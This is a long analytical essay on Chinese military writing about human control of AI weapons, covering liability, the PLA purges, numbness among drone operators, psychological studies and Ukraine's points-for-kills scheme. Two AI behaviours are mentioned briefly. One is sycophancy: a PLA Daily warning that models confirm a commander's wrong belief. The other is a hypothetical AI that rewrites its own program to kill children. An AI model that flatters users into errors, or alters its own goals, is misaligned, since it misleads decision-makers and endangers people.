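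Distrust of the machine is also a weaker argument for a human supervisor than it seems, because the supervisor often depends on the machine for information. Wang and colleagues found authors who feared that algorithms would trap commanders in "information cocoons", where they see only the evidence the system shows them. Others worried that AI would make mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody would think to look for them. More recently, the South China Morning Post reported a warning in PLA Daily about "sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong. If a commander wrongly believes that an enemy fleet is heading north, such a model may confirm it, and having a person in the loop does not prevent the mistake.

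A person with separate information, such as a photograph from another source or a scout's report, is a much better safeguard. So is testing the weapon before deployment. The experts in Bresnick's study favoured developing military AI, but they thought the PLA's testing was not robust enough. Takagi likewise concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well, contrary to some American experts who think Chinese theorists overlook them.

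### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Writers in PLA Daily often give responsibility as a reason. A 2025 article cited by Lim argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The 2024 New Year's Eve article reported by The Star also gave accountability as one reason to keep AI a tool. In the March 2026 press statement on human control, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that giving algorithms power over life and death erodes ethical restraints and responsibility in war.

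Few of these writers explain who would answer for what. Chen Cong tried to in a 2018 article on the law of military AI, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan summarise. Chen Cong divides cases by how the person and the machine share the decision:

| How the decision is made | Typical use | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| The machine may decide alone | Air defence and other tasks that need very fast decisions | The developer, if people had no part in the decision |
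| Person and machine work as a team, and the person decides | Joint operations by people and machines | The people, for the consequences of human error |
| The machine only advises | Data, simulations and predictions for a commander | The commander |

In the last and simplest case, software predicts that a building is empty and a commander destroys it with a family inside. The commander made the decision and is responsible for it, although a court might ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the prediction.

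Responsibility is harder to judge when people and machines act as a team. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers operating it accepted the classification and fired. Chen Cong holds people liable for human error, but the summary does not cover errors that a machine makes and a person accepts. Such cases may become the most common kind if operators have only seconds to decide.

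Making the developer liable when the machine acts alone is appealing because the developer had the best chance to find the fault. But if the developer warned the army not to use the system near airliners, and a commander switched it on beside a busy air route, most people would blame the commander. Under this rule, commanders worried about their careers might also choose a more autonomous setting just to avoid liability, because they would be liable for the result if they took the machine's advice but could blame the developer if they let the machine decide.

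Other Chinese authors worry that there will be too many people to blame. Pollpeter and Kerrigan list candidates from these authors' articles, including the weapon's controllers, programmers, dealers, purchasers, maintainers and field commanders, and even the weapon itself. In PLA Daily, Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu feared a "diffusion of responsibility". If a drone kills a farmer because of a small programming fault, a late repair and a careless order, each person involved can say that somebody else did more to cause the death. Air crash investigators face the same difficulty and often manage to divide the blame, so diffusion makes justice slower and weaker but not impossible.

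A more radical idea is the "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Zhang and Yang list it among the main ethical problems of lethal autonomous weapons. Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers who could be held responsible when a weapon makes its own choices. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong target, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices are theirs. The commander cannot predict or control those choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, so using such a weapon is wrong.

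Sparrow argues that nobody can be blamed for what some autonomous weapons do, which differs from diffusion of responsibility, where several people share the blame. His argument applies only to weapons so autonomous that neither the programmer nor the commander controls their choices. It does not cover a missile that follows fixed rules, however many people worked on it.

The usual reply is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for releasing it, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose beside a school is to blame when it bites a child, even though nobody could have said which child it would bite. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with a remark by the American admiral Hyman Rickover that people who delegate responsibility still have it. This reply closes much of the gap but not all of it, because taking a reckless risk is usually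 a lesser wrong than deliberately killing someone, and a commander who took every reasonable precaution may have done no wrong at all.

States are easier to hold responsible than individuals. Pacholska (2022) argued in the *Israel Law Review* that some military AI causes conceptual problems for individual responsibility but raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. The First Additional Protocol, which binds China, makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. A country whose civilians died could therefore make a claim against China without first deciding whether a programmer or a colonel was at fault. But compensation from the state does little to make an individual officer more careful.

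Responsibility can also be assigned without giving anyone much control. The PLA could make the commander of a drone unit answerable for every attack by its drones, which would settle whom to put on trial. But if the drones chose their own targets, the commander would be answering for decisions that someone else, or no one, had made. For this to be fair, the PLA would have to give the commander enough time and information to prevent a wrongful attack.

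### What better machines would change

Suppose a ship's missile defence fired at the wrong target once in ten thousand attacks, while a human crew did so five times. Anyone who wanted the crew involved only because the machine was unreliable should now want the crew removed. Some Chinese authors word their support for human control in ways that would allow such a change. Zhang and Yang called a combination of humans and machines the "current" optimum, and authors in Takagi's sample expected humans to rule the battlefield for the "foreseeable future".

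The Party would still want to be able to direct the weapon and stop it, because even an accurate weapon could be used for someone else's purposes. Someone would also have to answer for the one mistaken attack. Even if Maoist doctrine's claim about creativity turned out to be false, part of the doctrine would survive, because people would still have to decide what the war was for.

These lasting reasons do not necessarily justify close control, however. A secure recall signal might satisfy the Party, and a regulation naming a liable officer might satisfy the lawyers. Distrust of the machines is the strongest reason for checking each target, but it is also the reason technical progress is most likely to weaken.

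### The purges and the missing commanders

All these arguments depend on the PLA having competent commanders, and Lim argues that Xi is removing them. According to the China Leadership Monitor, the current purges began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and have removed several dozen generals and admirals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. Lim also cites an estimate that the PLA has permanently filled barely a fifth of its key leadership posts.

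Lim connects these purges with AI. Bresnick and two CSET colleagues argued in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may use AI to make up for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. Lim replies that the PLA's own newspaper has argued for years that experienced commanders are irreplaceable, so if the leaders replaced them with AI, they would be imposing a change the military has never publicly endorsed.

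It might also fail for technical reasons. Frightened officers exaggerate how ready their units are, so software that learns from their reports overestimates readiness too. At the end of 2025 the commission itself issued disciplinary rules against fabricated training results. Lim applies this argument only to systems that depend on human reporting, such as those that advise commanders on readiness and supplies. A drone that recognises ships from camera images is much less affected.

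There is good evidence that this purge differs from earlier ones. In *PLA Watch #17*, Saunders cites Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, who found that the purges of 2013 to 2015 largely spared operational commanders. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* reports that in this purge the armed services lost the largest number of senior people, followed by the theatre commands, which would direct a war.

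But losing generals does not mean losing the people who would supervise intelligent weapons. A captain or a colonel is more likely to approve a drone strike than a member of the Central Military Commission, and Lim gives little evidence about captains. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counts more than 200 senior officers implicated since Xi began his campaign after the 2012 Party congress, yet judges that "the command system endures". Lim also reports Wuthnow's view that the disruption is temporary. Wuthnow expects better-qualified commanders by the late 2020s, but fears that they will have less standing to contradict Xi if he is too optimistic about a war.

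The experience the PLA has lost may not be the kind it needs, either. Zhang Youxia fought in China's conflict with Vietnam, long before anyone supervised a swarm of drones. He could probably have told Xi what a battle is like and how plans go wrong, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to fight. It is less clear that he could have spotted a faulty target classification. Younger officers who have trained with the systems might do that better, if they are not afraid to report what they find.

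The timing is also evidence against seeing AI mainly as a remedy for the purges. Xi called for faster intelligentization in October 2017, almost six years before the present wave of purges began. Doubts about officers also predate that wave. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article in their survey that proposed AI as a cure for these failings. Wang and colleagues still consider it a possibility worth watching, and the empty posts since 2023 have given Xi a stronger reason to try it.

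## What do they mean by dehumanisation and killing as a game?

Some Chinese authors doubt that a person in charge of intelligent weapons will take killing seriously, an assumption behind most arguments for human control. They fear that people who fight through screens will become numb to what they do, and that the public at home will stop caring.

### The argument step by step

Two short articles contain most of the argument. In July 2018 Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang published "智能化战争的伦理审视" ("An Ethical Examination of Intelligent Warfare") in *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue Bao*, a Chinese social-science newspaper. Pollpeter and Kerrigan drew on it in their CNA survey for a theme they called "numbness toward killing". In April 2020 Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu, who also feared the diffusion of responsibility, warned readers of PLA Daily about an "ethical black hole". Put together, the argument runs like this:

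1. The operator is far from the battlefield and sees it on a screen.
2. The operator does not feel the fear, pain and death there.
3. Killing shrinks to a byte or a line of code.
4. The operator's moral judgement weakens.
5. The public grows indifferent to the war.
6. War becomes easier to choose.
7. The weaker side may turn to terrorism.

The first step is a fact about remotely controlled weapons. The second is true in one sense, because nobody can shoot an operator on another continent. But the argument works only if operators are also unmoved by other people's deaths, and someone who is safe can still be horrified by them.

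Distance probably makes killing easier. Wilks (2019), in *Weapons, War and Ethics*, cites Dave Grossman's *On Killing* for the observation that many people are pacifists with a knife at two feet but willing killers with a sniper rifle at two miles. But these cases differ in more than distance. The person with the knife may be stabbed, while the sniper is fairly safe and sees the target enlarged through a telescopic sight, much as a drone operator does through a camera. If danger or physical contact matters more than distance, a drone crew differs less from a sniper or a gunner than the argument suggests.

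The third step is a metaphor. A drone operator sees video of a person and doesn't see the code, so the phrase describes the software better than anyone's experience.

Wu and Qiao assert the fourth step more than they argue for it. In Metcalf's translation, they write that a long time on the virtual battlefield "may lead to confusion in the judgment of real values", and from there to a lack of morality and a distorted idea of war. But people can feel less without judging worse. Surgeons, for example, get used to cutting people open but still care whether the patient lives. Studies of drone crews would have to show whether the same is true of them.

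The fifth step begins a separate argument. The public does not watch the operator's screen, so the operator's numbness cannot be what makes the public indifferent. A more likely cause is that few of the country's own soldiers are dying. This second argument is about countries rather than operators, and it could be right even if every operator were tormented by guilt.

Wu and Qiao do give reasons for the last two steps. They argue that intelligent weapons make fighting more efficient and wars shorter, which lowers the threshold for starting one. The side without such weapons may then, in their view, have no recourse but terrorism. The second claim is too strong, since a weaker side can also hide, negotiate or buy cheap drones.

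### Three meanings of dehumanisation

The word "dehumanisation" covers three complaints in this debate. The first is that attackers treat the target as data. The second is that attackers stop feeling the weight of killing, which Wu and Qiao call numbness. The third is that no human makes the decision.

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) make the first complaint in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, where they describe war as increasingly a fight with a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy". Colonel Chen Chien-yuan, who teaches at Taiwan's National Defense University (separate from the PLA's), made the same complaint seven years earlier. In *武裝無人機之軍事倫理問題研究* ("A Study of the Military Ethics of Armed Drones"), Chen (2018) wrote that people now die because they fit a computer's criteria, whether or not they are terrorists.

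Colonel Chen Chien-yuan gives the example of the American "signature strike", in which the attackers don't know who the targets are and choose them by apparent age and sex, location and what they seem to be doing. Chen reports, citing the security writer Bruce Schneier, that half of the drone killings in Pakistan in 2009 and 2010 came from signature strikes. A farmer who carries a rifle and meets other armed men could fit the pattern without being a fighter. But criteria can also protect people, since a rule that excluded children might save a boy whom a frightened soldier would have shot.

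The colonel also claims that armed drones make surrender impossible and so turn war into simple slaughter. That goes too far, since Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American reconnaissance drone in 1991, having guessed correctly that somebody was watching. The claim is more convincing for a weapon that no human is monitoring, which would have to recognise a white flag by itself.

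The third complaint appears in Zhang and Yang's 2021 study of lethal autonomous weapons. They blame the responsibility gap on the "dehumanization of lethal decision-making" (Metcalf's translation). The defence ministry's warning in March 2026 against giving algorithms power over life and death is another example of this complaint.

The three complaints can apply separately or together:

| Case | Target treated as data? | Attacker feels less? | No human decides? |
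|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier shoots an enemy a few metres away | No | Least likely | No |
| A drone crew attacks a commander it has followed for days | Partly | Yes, if Wu and Qiao are right | No |
| A drone crew attacks strangers who fit a pattern | Yes | Yes, if Wu and Qiao are right | No |
| A weapon finds and attacks people by itself | Yes | Nobody is there to feel anything | Yes |

### A numb person in the loop

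The two middle rows are a problem for Chinese authors who offer human control as the answer. A drone operator who looks at a screen and presses a button is by definition in the loop, so the worry about numbness concerns people who already have the control these authors want to preserve. If such operators kill too easily, a rule that only humans may fire does not help.

Hong blamed "off-site, non-intuitive, and non-contact" fighting for weakening moral restraint. Hong wants humans to keep the right to fire, but the American drone crews who fought this way already had it. Wu and Qiao's article has a similar gap. They begin with people confused by the virtual battlefield and end by hoping for technology that is "controlled and beneficial to people", but they don't explain how confused people will control it well.

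Taken alone, the worry about numbness could favour autonomous weapons. A machine has no conscience to dull, and if it did the killing, nobody would spend years at a screen getting used to death. Chen Chien-yuan repeats a related argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that soldiers murder, rape and loot, while a computer with ethical rules would be more likely to obey the law. Chen rejects this because nobody can write such rules into a weapon's code, and concludes that drones should not decide whether to fire or at whom. His answer depends on 2018 technology, so better software would weaken it. It also returns the decision to the operator who presses the button, whom Chen accuses in the same article of treating killing as a video game.

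Hong could reply that a numb operator is still better than no operator. An operator who feels very little may still notice that the man with the rifle is herding goats. Operators can also refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish them if they obey it. This takes attention, knowledge of the law and some fear of the consequences, but not much feeling. It is a good reply, but if attention and punishment protect civilians, moral feeling matters less than Hong and Wu and Qiao suggest. A numb operator adds little protection if civilians depend on moral feeling instead.

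A better solution is to treat the two complaints as separate problems that need separate remedies. Chen Chien-yuan (2018) comes close to this in a second article, *「人工智慧AI」無人艦艇軍事倫理問題初探* ("A First Look at the Military Ethics of AI Uncrewed Ships"), written for Taiwan's navy journal. It discusses *zizhu kaihuo quan* (自主開火權, a machine's right to fire by itself) and *zhanzheng youxihua* (戰爭遊戲化, the turning of war into a game) under separate headings.

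Under the first heading, dehumanisation, the colonel argues from speed, as some PLA authors do. A drone that must wait for permission from a distant bunker will probably lose a dogfight with one that may fire at once. The colonel infers that future weapons will certainly have the right to fire by themselves, and asks for strict checks on the orders they receive. The second heading, killing as a game, concerns what human operators perceive, which no rule about who may fire would change. Remote equipment transmits only a little sight and sound, so an operator who presses the button sees only a figure on the screen change its posture.

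For AI weapons generally, the colonel proposes to work on the commanders, through basic military education and an organisation in which people check one another. This at least addresses the person in the loop. The PLA could do the same, because its ethics training, according to Metcalf, also covers soldiers who use ever more lethal weapons. But that training exists mainly to produce loyal troops, and loyalty does not necessarily make an operator reluctant to kill. If the screen causes the numbness, a more direct remedy would be to change what operators see and how they work, for instance by showing crews what a strike did to the people on the ground, or by limiting how long anyone serves.

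Automation could also make the problem worse even if a human still approves each attack. A crew that follows one man for a week may see him eat with his children. An operator who has three seconds to approve each proposal from a swarm sees a marked shape and a recommendation. The operator has much less information to judge by, and sees much less that could make them feel anything about the attack.

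Metcalf's findings may explain why PLA authors keep prescribing control. Although these authors often mention theoretical issues such as dehumanisation, Metcalf found that their discussions tend to end with the practical problem of controlling an autonomous system. Control is a reasonable response to the fear of a machine that decides by itself, but not to the fear that people will become numb to killing, because in that case the fault lies with a person following orders.

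### The same worry in Taiwan

Chen Chien-yuan's articles show that the worry is not limited to the PLA. The air force article expresses it more vividly than anything in Metcalf's translations. The colonel writes that killers used to find the eyes of the dying hardest to bear but now only press a key, and that when killing becomes a video game, human life will be worth no more than weeds. The navy article adds that AI weapons cut the public off from the wars fought in its name, and that neutral names contribute to this because "fully automated weapon system" arouses much less disgust than "killing robot", though both describe a machine that kills. In 2025, two PLA air defence officers gave a similarly neutral name, "order-dispatch", to software that assigns attacks.

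Taiwanese writing on this subject is not fully independent of the mainland's, however. Chen Chien-yuan writes that separating fighters from the battlefield lowers their psychological and moral barriers to killing, and the only source cited in that section is a 2014 article on the website of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Chen also cites the PLA's own news site for the claim that drone warfare has no victors, only slaughter, and *Kill Chain*, a book by the American-based journalist Andrew Cockburn, for the comparison with a video game. Writers on both sides of the Taiwan Strait were largely reacting to the same American drone strikes, and partly reading the same accounts of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each side had studied its own operators.

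The colonel's material also contains some evidence against numbness. In the air force article, an American drone operator named Bryant felt sick when he left the service and saw that his unit had killed 1,626 people. He later suffered from war trauma. One man's case proves little about operators in general, but he clearly did not experience the killing as a game. In the navy article, the colonel wonders whether remote operators might feel guilty about being physically safe while their decisions killed people.

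The Taiwanese articles also go further in what they question. The colonel asks whether Taiwan should stop developing AI weapons altogether, even though it is short of recruits and the PLA is ahead. Wu and Qiao want control over the technology but do not ask whether China should do without it.

### How common is the concern?

Numbness was a minor theme even in the years when Wu and Qiao were writing. The three articles behind the finding on numbness would make up less than 6 per cent of Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample. The theme is real, but it would be wrong to call it a general anxiety in the PLA.

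Two later articles by civilian academics suggest that other dangers have attracted more attention. He Jie and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能应用于军事的伦理问题* ("Ethical Problems of Applying AI to the Military"), list target identification and moral judgement, responsibility, and disasters caused by loss of control. Wang Yingming and Shi Chao (2025), in *进攻性人工智能的道德考量与全球治理* ("Moral Considerations and Global Governance of Offensive AI"), list blurred responsibility, threats to privacy and machine judgements that people cannot control. They want humans to have "moral sovereignty" over machines. Both lists are closer to the fear that humans will not make the decisions than to the fear that they will make them without feeling. However, the lists come from the articles' abstracts, which have little room for other concerns, and the academics work at a medical university and a petroleum university, so the articles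 are poor evidence of opinion in the PLA.

It is unknown whether PLA authors repeated the argument about numbness in 2025 and 2026, or whether any of them applied it to the war in Ukraine, where soldiers publish videos of drone attacks and units earn points for confirmed kills. Chinese military researchers have studied that war. Zhao Xiaozhuo's *Evolving Forms of War*, an essay by a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, credits cheap drones and social media with helping Ukraine destroy Russian tanks and aircraft. An author can assess the drones' military results in this way without considering how flying them affected the operators.

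## Does killing through a screen make people numb to it?

Chinese authors who fear this numbing effect write that "research has shown" that people grow bolder and more violent in virtual worlds, but they don't say which research they mean. Psychological research on online behaviour and violent video games roughly fits the description, but neither subject has much to do with people who know that their targets are real.

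In 2004 the American psychologist John Suler described an "online disinhibition effect", in which people do things online that they would not do face to face, partly because they are anonymous and invisible and nobody in authority seems to be present. A drone crew is invisible to its target, but its superiors know the operators' names, talk to them during the mission and keep the video. A 1998 review by Tom Postmes and Russell Spears also casts doubt on the general idea. It combined 60 studies of anonymity in groups and found that anonymous people did not reliably turn violent but tended to follow their group's norms, so anonymity could make a disciplined unit more careful and a vicious one worse.

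Studies of violent video games have found a small effect on aggression or none. Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time, and found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive. Aaron Drummond and colleagues (2020) combined 28 such studies and found a correlation of about 0.06 between playing violent games and aggression, which would account for roughly a third of one per cent of the variation in aggression. Simone Kühn and colleagues had adults play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months, and found no meaningful change in aggression or empathy compared with adults who played *The Sims* or nothing.

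The Chinese claim is obviously true in one sense, since an ordinary teenager may shoot fifty people in a game in an afternoon, but the teenager does it because nobody dies. Game research therefore cannot show whether people shoot as freely when the figure on the screen is a living person.

### The "PlayStation" warning

The comparison with games was common in the West before Chinese authors took it up. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on targeted killing. He warned that operators who worked thousands of miles from the battlefield, entirely through screens and audio feeds, might develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing. He presented this as a risk, not a finding. He proposed training to teach respect for the law of war to operators who had never faced the dangers of battle. Later that year,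 British peace campaigners used the phrase in the title of a report.

Nobody has shown that PLA authors got the idea from Alston. It would not be surprising, given how heavily they rely on foreign work.

American drone crews liked to say that they were eighteen inches from the battlefield, the distance from the eye to the screen. In 2011 the geographer Derek Gregory argued that the video did draw them in, but towards their own side, because they talked by radio to the soldiers they were protecting and only watched the people below. This would explain how a crew could care a great deal about what happened on the ground and still mistake a group of villagers for an enemy unit.

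The fear that the public will stop caring also appears in Western writing. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Neania Buehler predicted "ho-hum complacency" among Americans who watched robots fight on television.

### What distance does in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on how distance affects people's willingness to hurt someone date from the early 1960s. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and received no shocks. When he sat in another room and the volunteers heard only his banging on the wall, 65 per cent went on to the highest voltage. When they could also hear his voice, 62.5 per cent did. The figure fell to 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

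Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment closer to remote killing. They asked volunteers to put ladybirds into a grinding machine that, unknown to the volunteers, left the insects unharmed. People who operated the machine over a video link tried to kill more ladybirds than people in the same room as the machine.

These results support the claim that distance makes it easier to do harm. They do not show that people get used to doing harm, because the volunteers took part only briefly, whereas a drone operator may serve for years. Nor were Milgram's volunteers numb: many sweated, trembled and stammered, and some of them still carried on to the end. Any distress reported in the surveys of drone crews is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

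### What happened to the drone crews

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used the medical records of everyone who flew for the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011 to compare the mental health of drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft. The comparison indirectly tests whether screens numb people to killing, because numb drone crews should have few of the troubles that combat causes. According to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (2013), the study compared 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft on 12 mental-health outcomes. The drone pilots' raw rate was 60 per cent higher, Time reported, but the difference was no longer significant after Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental-health problems.

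Otto had expected the drone pilots to do worse because a drone pilot may watch the same piece of ground for days and see the carnage after a strike, while a jet pilot leaves as soon as possible. In *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, Kelly quotes her explanation from The New York Times. Jet pilots see much less of their victims, even though they are physically closer to them.

Medical records miss many cases, however. An American pilot with a mental-health diagnosis stops flying until the Air Force grants a waiver, so pilots have a strong reason not to report symptoms. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Medical records had put the figure below 1 per cent. The rate among troops returning from deployment was between 10 and 18 per cent.

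The burden may also fall unevenly within a crew. In Air Force records up to June 2019, drone pilots had less than half the rate of mental and behavioural diagnoses found in other Air Force jobs. The crew members who worked the cameras and coordinated intelligence had about the same overall rate as people in those other jobs, but a 32 per cent higher rate of PTSD.

Evidence from outside the US Air Force is mixed. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators, 78 per cent of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level for a diagnosis, but an average across 41 people could easily hide a few who were badly affected.

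Doctors at PLA hospitals have reviewed this research, and they disagree with the newspaper writers who fear that operators feel nothing. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* that "physical distance does not imply psychological detachment". They cite a study of US Army drone operators in which 8.2 per cent developed PTSD within 24 months, and report that operators who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only watch. They also describe crews who repeatedly review footage of their own strikes. On this evidence, showing crews the results of their strikes to counter numbness could harm them psychologically.

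This evidence doesn't rule out numbness. Xue and colleagues list emotional numbing among the prominent symptoms of drone operators with PTSD, so an operator can be numb because the killing affected them badly. Wu and Qiao's argument doesn't account for such operators. The surveys also counted only symptoms, so they don't show whether operators kill more readily with practice. Testing that would require comparing the doubtful targets operators accept in their first month with those they accept in their third year. An air force has the recordings to do this but is unlikely to publish the results.

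### Points for kills in Ukraine

*How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War* (Beehner and Poltorakov, 2026) defines gamification as the use of points, leaderboards, rewards and similar devices in activities that are not games. Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, has points, leaderboards and rewards.

A unit uploads video of a strike to DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, check it. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two videos, typically one from the attacking drone and one from a drone watching overhead. The unit earns points, which it then spends in an online shop that sells drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment.

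Officials change the points as the war changes. The values below come from the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (July 2025) and The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (November 2025).

| Result | Points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | BBC |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | BBC |
| Tank damaged | 20 | BBC |
| Soldier killed | 6, previously 2 | BBC |
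| Soldier killed, after a later increase | 12 | The Guardian |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | The Guardian |
| Soldier captured with a drone | 120 | The Guardian |

Raising the reward for a soldier from 2 points to 6 cut the relative value of a tank from twenty soldiers to fewer than seven. Russia had begun to keep its vehicles back and send small groups forward on foot, and Ukraine wanted its crews to target those groups. The government has since classified the values, but it still announces some changes. On 4 December 2026 the defence ministry said that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for downing a jet-powered drone as for an ordinary Shahed-type one (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

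Ukrainian officials told The Guardian that crews in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025. In April 2026, Ukrainian drones killed or wounded more than 35,200. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that recorded drone hits of every kind rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that units have ordered more than 500,000 drones with their points.

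It is hard to say how much of the killing is due to the points, because the number of drone units taking part also rose, from 95 in August 2025 to 400 by early November, and Russia was sending more men forward on foot. Mykhailo Fedorov told the BBC when he was digital minister that "when we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes". He was in a position to know, but he was also defending a scheme he had created.

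Supporters can point out that the scheme gets equipment quickly to the crews who use it well, and that the videos show which drones work. A soldier called Jack said the rewards gave his worn-out comrades some motivation. Noah Greene recommends the same kind of platform to NATO in Encompass' *A Brave1 for NATO*. Because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange, the scheme also awards ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, which gives crews a reason to spare lives.

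Other soldiers dislike the points system. One who called himself Dymytro complained to the BBC that units claimed one another's hits and attacked already disabled vehicles just to earn more points. Parker (2026), in *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’*, reports that Sir Rich Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, was uncomfortable watching a screen in a Ukrainian headquarters where the running total of Russians killed went up by eight in two hours.

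Dymytro's complaint is more worrying than Knighton's discomfort. A second strike on a wrecked lorry wastes a drone, but if crews earn more for a dead soldier than for a wounded one, they have a reason to strike a wounded man again, although the law protects him once he can no longer fight. Surrender raises a similar problem. The Washington Post describes a video that a Ukrainian brigade submitted for points. A Russian soldier sees the drone, throws his hands above his head and begins to run before it kills him. He may have been surrendering or merely terrified. The crew of a one-way attack drone has about a second to decide which, and cannot use that drone to take him prisoner. Neither example shows that crews break the law for points, but if they did and the checkers missed it, the scheme would reward them.

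Fedorov, by then first deputy prime minister, told The Guardian that officials had become "pretty much emotionless" about putting a price on lives. He blamed four years of war and the fear of what Russian troops would do to civilians. The operators themselves work between 250 metres and 3 kilometres from the front, so they are hardly the safe, distant people Wu and Qiao had in mind.

For *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare*, Harbaugh (2025) spent 20 hours in a bunker with one drone crew while Russian drones struck around them. The crew followed a soldier through the rubble for four hours so that he would lead them to others. Then they blew up the building he had entered, exchanged a high five and typed the kill into a spreadsheet. The pilot said they sometimes saw men crawl out before dying. Harbaugh, a former US Navy pilot, called this way of killing "as intimate as it is efficient".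 The crew seem callous, but they saw their victim as a man and knew what they had done to him. Infantrymen have always celebrated kills too, so it is hard to attribute the crew's callousness to the screen.

### Systematic killing without passion

Two arguments against killing by machine would still apply even if no operator became numb to killing. Renic and Schwarz (2023) make the first in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They object to killing that puts calculation, classification and efficient elimination before everything else, and they argue that lethal autonomous weapons always kill this way. They do not object to organisation in war as such.

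The people being attacked suffer first, because a system sorts them into a category and attacks the category, so an individual has no chance to show that he does not belong in it. The attackers change too, because each does a small authorised part of a routine and nobody has to make a moral decision about the whole. One of Renic and Schwarz's examples is the Second Boer War, when the British swept the country in drives organised like a shooting party and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but the running total on the wall in Knighton's account looks very much like that bag.

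Their historical cases are limited evidence, however, because in colonial massacres and genocides the leaders had already decided to treat whole populations as enemies, and the system carried out that decision. An efficient system carrying out a lawful order might do far less harm. The British drives swept up women and children, whereas the published Ukrainian values are for soldiers and military equipment. The history does show that large numbers of people can take part in terrible killing without hatred, so a lack of rage does not guarantee that people will act decently.

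### The loss of moral skill

Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is concerned with a slower process called moral deskilling. Soldiers acquire military virtues largely through practice on the job. If machines make the decisions, soldiers stop practising, and after some years the army still has its code of conduct but few people who can apply it.

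Güneysu draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 explained ordinary people's participation in massacres by authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation. In Güneysu's version, operators come to treat a weapon that has been right many times as an authority, and follow its suggestions as they would a seasoned veteran's orders. Checking those suggestions becomes routine, and the operators come to see the people killed as numbers. Güneysu therefore doubts that meaningful human control will help much, because the person in control will be too trusting, too slow or too badly informed to exercise it.

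This is a prediction, and nobody has measured the effect in an army. Some of the reasoning is far-fetched, as when Güneysu imagines an AI that rewrites its own program to kill schoolchildren before they can be conscripted. But the central point is sound, and it applies to the PLA officers who want people on the loop. An officer who has watched a machine choose correctly nine hundred times has had no practice in choosing, and will need that skill most when the machine fails. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots and make their pilots practise emergencies in simulators. An army could make its officers practise judging doubtful targets in the same way, so the loss of skill is a danger but not inevitable.

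### The case for cooler killing

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that emotions often make soldiers behave worse in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, argues that engineers can build machines without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. There is good evidence that emotions can do this. In a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, US Army researchers found that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. Fear is dangerous too, for example when a sentry at a checkpoint has perhaps two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a family.

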